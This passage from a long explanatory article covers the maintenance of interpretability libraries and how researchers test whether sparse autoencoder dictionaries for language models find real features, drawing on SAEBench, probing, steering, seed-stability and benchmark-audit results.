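Few people maintain this software. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, ran TransformerLens for several years after Nanda moved on to other work. In 2025, an appeal on the funding site Manifund asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a junior contributor. The full goal of $30,000 would have supported the library for the rest of the year. One commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library. Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later reported funding through the end of the year. These sums are small compared with the millions of dollars DANDI has received, although DANDI also has to store and check data.

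Meyer then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, a former colleague, became the main maintainer in February 2026. The handover seems to have gone well, since version 3 came out two months later. But Larson had only started contributing the previous autumn, and the project might have stalled if Meyer hadn't known someone suitable. Larson is now developing a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft adapters for new architectures. This could remove much of the routine work, though somebody would still have to check the drafts.

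SAELens and Neuronpedia both belong to Decode Research. David Chanin leads development of SAELens, and Johnny Lin founded Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

None of these tools work on models whose weights are secret, including the strongest models, which outsiders can use only by sending prompts and reading answers. Visitors to Neuronpedia can view graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't generate new ones or switch off a feature to test Anthropic's interpretation. Hanna and colleagues' experiments on Gemma showed that two of Anthropic's findings also hold in a small open model, but they could not check the original findings in Claude itself.

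## Testing whether a released dictionary can be relied on

Researchers can't score a dictionary against known answers the way they score spike sorters, because nobody has a correct list of a language model's features, even though they can see every activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether a single true list exists. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, none of which is conclusive.

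| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The dictionary keeps most of the information in the activations | Whether individual features mean anything |
| Planted features | The method can recover known features from artificial activations | Whether real activations resemble the artificial ones |
| Practical task | The features help with something people want to do | Whether they match the model's own concepts |
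| Intervention | Changing a feature changes the model's output | Whether the model normally uses the feature that way |
| Random control | The score depends on something learned in training | Whether training found the right features |

### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Reconstruction is the most common test, partly because training already minimises the error. One version measures how much worse the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. Let H be the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with reconstructions, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace the activations. Then

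loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

If the three losses were 2, 2.4 and 10, the score would be (2.4 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10) = 0.95.

A dictionary can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without having meaningful features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. It would have an entry for every possible activation, so it would explain nothing.

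*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove a dictionary's features are correct.

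### Eight scores for 200 dictionaries

Most papers introducing a new type of autoencoder had mainly reported how well it reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether better training scores led to better results on other tests. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types on the same text, using one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with roughly 20 to 1,000 active at once, and each received eight scores.

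| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with reconstructions and checks how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Asks a language model to label a feature and then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Tries to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few features |
| RAVEL | Changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same |
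| Absorption | Looks for gaps in general features |
| Unlearning | Suppresses features to remove knowledge of dangerous biology but keep other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switches off features to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switches off the features for one category and checks that classifiers for the others still work |

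Training scores predicted performance on the other measures poorly. With fewer than 100 active features, Matryoshka dictionaries ranked fifth of the seven types in reconstruction, but in the usual range of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures: sparse probing, RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. ReLU dictionaries, the oldest type, had the worst reconstruction, but the largest of them were the best at recognising a concept from a single feature when more than 200 features were active.

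Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to label, but most types scored worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Some results did not carry over between models. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts in the test only weakly.

SAEBench takes about two hours per dictionary on one consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of preparation, so small groups can run it. The scores mainly help people choose between dictionaries. On several tasks, simpler methods that don't use a dictionary did better than any of the autoencoders.

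### A mammal feature that misses pigs

The absorption score measures a fault that sparsity makes more likely. Suppose a text about dogs produces the activation (1, 0) and a text about pigs produces (1, 1), where the first number stands for "mammal" and the second for whatever else distinguishes pigs. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both features to describe a pig, so with a penalty of 0.1 per active feature, the total penalty is 0.2.

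If we replace the second direction with (0.71, 0.71), the same direction as the pig activation, this feature can rebuild the activation alone with a penalty of 0.1, so training favours this second dictionary. But its "mammal" feature is no longer active on pigs, because the pig feature now includes the mammal component.

In the same example, feature splitting would give a larger dictionary separate features for pets, farm animals and whales instead of one for mammals. That is inconvenient, but a user who browses the dictionary can find them all. Absorption is harder to notice because every text that activates the mammal feature mentions a mammal, so the label looks right. In the terms used to score spike sorters, the feature has perfect precision but incomplete recall.

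*A is for Absorption* studied feature absorption using spelling, where the right answer is easy to check. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary classifier for each letter, then calculate how much of the letter's signal comes from features other than its main ones.

Dictionaries trained with the Matryoshka method had the best absorption scores in SAEBench, and their scores worsened only slightly as the dictionaries grew. This supports Google's decision to use the method for Gemma Scope 2, although the absorption test is based on first letters and may not predict how many gaps there are in a feature for, say, legal language.

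### Dictionaries against ordinary classifiers

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. If a dictionary separates activations into meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few relevant features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope.

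For each task, the team chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers, and trained a simple classifier, called a dictionary probe, on them. They also trained five kinds of ordinary classifier directly on the activations. They then asked whether adding dictionary probes to the options would help a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new examples.

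With plenty of data, the researcher would have picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without dictionary probes. Dictionaries also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, a standard classifier, they did no better when some training labels were wrong and often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French.

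Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes. They used one dataset and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 tasks, the dictionaries' share of wins rose from about 2% to 20%. The share fell to 9% when they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from the whole text, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

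Dictionaries did help the team find bad data. One feature for ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models later checked a sample of the labels and, by majority vote, rejected about a quarter of them. Logistic regression also helped reveal such errors, but the feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately.

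Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to AI safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. No single dictionary feature could fit the training data, and a probe with about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chats closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when trained on the dictionary's reconstructions, which suggests that they had lost relevant information.

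The DeepMind team decided to do less fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and negative findings from other groups. But it said dictionaries were still promising for exploring unexplained behaviour, and several of the same people released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on SAEBench, questioned what such experiments test, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because nothing guarantees that a classifier restricted to a few concepts will do so. Marks suggested that a fairer test would let a person read the labels and decide which features the classifier may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one implied the dictionary had missed the right concepts.

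Marks is right that the result could be due to either a bad dictionary or an unhelpful way of using one. The result still matters to anyone who wants to detect harmful requests, since a linear probe takes less compute and works better. Marks's preferred test has also had mixed results. He had used a dictionary to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender, but he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

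### Steering on AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary features with other methods of steering and of recognising concepts in text. They sampled 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They then used language models to produce 144 training examples per concept, half of which did not contain the concept.

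For steering, Gemma answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. Half of the instructions were used to choose how strongly to steer, and the other half to score the result. Another language model gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives an overall score of zero.

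| Method | Recognising concepts (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
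| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means, a very simple method, did better than the dictionaries on both tests. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

In the two dictionary rows, recognition improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when the team chose features using the training examples instead of the labels, so the dictionaries often contained a suitable feature under another name. But counting words did nearly as well, and the features chosen this way were no better for steering.

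In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features more carefully, by comparing the activity of Gemma Scope features with users' tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench's scoring system, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original study, so better selection and labelling probably explain most of the gain.

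This is good evidence that some Gemma Scope features can be used to control the model. It is weaker evidence that users can find such a feature for a concept they choose, because Jørgensen and Hansen picked the concepts that matched best. Their simpler labels also made prompting work better, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

### One recipe, two lists of features

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three models. TopK autoencoders were less stable across seeds than ReLU ones trained with an older sparsity penalty.

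Spike sorters also give different results from one another. Six of them, run on an Allen Institute recording, had only 33 units in common. The percentages from that study and from Paulo and Belrose aren't comparable, because the two studies defined a match differently. But Paulo and Belrose's result is more worrying, because they ran the same program on the same data, whereas the six sorters were written by different people and used different methods.

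Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because two dictionaries can describe the same space using different directions. Similarly, a person can locate any place on a map by how far it lies to the north and east, or by how far it lies to the north-east and north-west. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that failed to recur across training runs were concentrated in regions of the activations that did recur, as if each run had drawn different axes through the same space.

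They also found that the features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features contributed little and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the wording. By pooling features from several runs, they made dictionaries that were more stable and explained as much of the variation as before.

A feature can recur across dictionaries and still be faulty, because dictionaries trained with the same recipe share its biases. If the sparsity penalty favours a mammal feature that misses pigs, it does so whatever the seed, and the faulty feature may well recur every time. Agreement between spike sorters is better evidence, because sorters with different methods are less likely to make the same mistake. In the simulated recordings, almost every false unit came from only one sorter.

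Agreement between different types of autoencoder would be better evidence that a feature is correct than agreement between seeds. Researchers could test this directly by training several dictionaries on artificial activations with planted features and counting how many of the recurring features match a planted one, as Buccino and colleagues did with simulated neurons. Until somebody does this, there is good reason to distrust features that don't recur, but recurrence isn't enough to establish that a feature is correct. High scores on other tests aren't enough either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that how a dictionary functions does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

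Sharing dictionaries hides differences between training runs, because everyone who downloads a given Gemma Scope dictionary gets the result of the same run. Two groups that report the same feature have therefore not confirmed that another run would find it. Few groups could retrain the whole collection, but a group could train a second dictionary for the one layer its result depends on. Developers could also release dictionaries trained from two or three random seeds for the most popular layers.

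### Random models and random dictionaries

A test of a dictionary should give a lower score when the language model has learned nothing. One way to check this is to randomise the model's weights, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues did in their 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. A dictionary could therefore have features that are active on particular words and easy to label, without revealing anything the model had learned. This is a serious objection to using labels alone as evidence, but it doesn't show that dictionaries for trained models contain only such features.

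Researchers can also randomise part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained dictionaries with versions whose encoder or decoder stays fixed at random values. In sparse probing with five features per concept, the partly random versions did only 3–8% worse. A version whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points reconstructed activations about as well as fully trained ReLU dictionaries, and sometimes better.

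These controls cast more doubt on the tests than on the dictionaries. Smith and colleagues still thought that dictionaries have far more structure than chance would produce. But if a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is poor evidence that the trained one found the model's own concepts.

### Auditing the benchmark

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later tested the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first scored one Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the seed of the test. The last column shows how far apart two scores, each from a single run, must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance.

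| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten features switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP, a dictionary that scored 0.17 could be no better than one that scored 0.09.

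Chanin then tracked the SCR and TPP scores of dictionaries through training. When the tests switched off 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a finished one. He also trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations with 16,384 planted features, and built a perfect one for comparison. SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35, even at its standard setting. Chanin recommends that people stop using SCR and TPP.

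Sparse probing followed the true quality of these dictionaries much better, but it was too easy. Almost every dictionary exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting one planted feature with a 16-feature probe, even though their learned directions matched the true ones with average scores of only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

The benchmark did worst at comparing small variations on one design, which is the comparison developers usually want to make. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant came out best with each seed.

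The audit weakens some of SAEBench's original conclusions, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka dictionaries did best. The results for RAVEL and sparse probing are better supported, and Chanin did not test the absorption score. The newer designs have therefore probably reduced absorption, but they haven't clearly made dictionaries more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on their probing tasks and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant.

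### A shared target that may be wrong

A shared benchmark lets developers compare their work without choosing their own tests, and it can expose weaknesses that training scores miss. But developers tend to build on whichever design scores best, so if the score is mostly noise, they may spend years refining a design that scored best by luck. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that progress is unclear unless methods measurably improve performance on a useful real-world task. Good scores on a practical task are less likely to mislead, but developers can focus on it too narrowly, and Marks's objection shows that people may disagree about what failure on it means.

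The record so far favours common benchmarks, provided that people keep testing and replacing them. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEBench's dictionaries to compare designs. SAEBench's maintainers then added a version of the group's 113-dataset test, which turned out to be the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. Chanin could find the faulty measures because everyone had access to the same code and dictionaries. If each group had used a private test, people might not have noticed that SCR scores some flawed dictionaries higher than a perfect one.

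New measures should pass the same checks before people adopt them. At a minimum, a perfect dictionary should score higher than a flawed one, and a trained dictionary should score higher than a random one by more than the noise.

### A proposal for auditing experiments

Benchmarks can't catch every error in a study that uses a dictionary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both papers were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

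Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, small corrections and partial results that would never become papers. Experts would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines, and a separate system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Some of their example guidelines apply directly to dictionaries. They recommend that researchers run their method on a random model, report results for randomly chosen examples as well as favourable ones, and check whether a feature misses cases because of absorption. They cite MIAME, a set of minimum reporting rules for experiments on gene activity, as a precedent.

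The guidelines are not meant to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct, which is sensible in a field where a recommended measure can prove faulty within a year. The platform would need many contributors and a maintainer, or it could go out of date as SpikeForest did. Guidelines would probably spread faster as code, like the International Brain Laboratory's quality criteria. SAELens or Neuronpedia could offer random controls and absorption checks in the same way.

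The record of dependencies may be the most useful part of the proposal. When Chanin showed that SCR was unreliable, nobody had a list of the papers in which researchers had chosen a design because of its SCR score. With such a record, researchers could find those papers and alert anyone who had built on their results.
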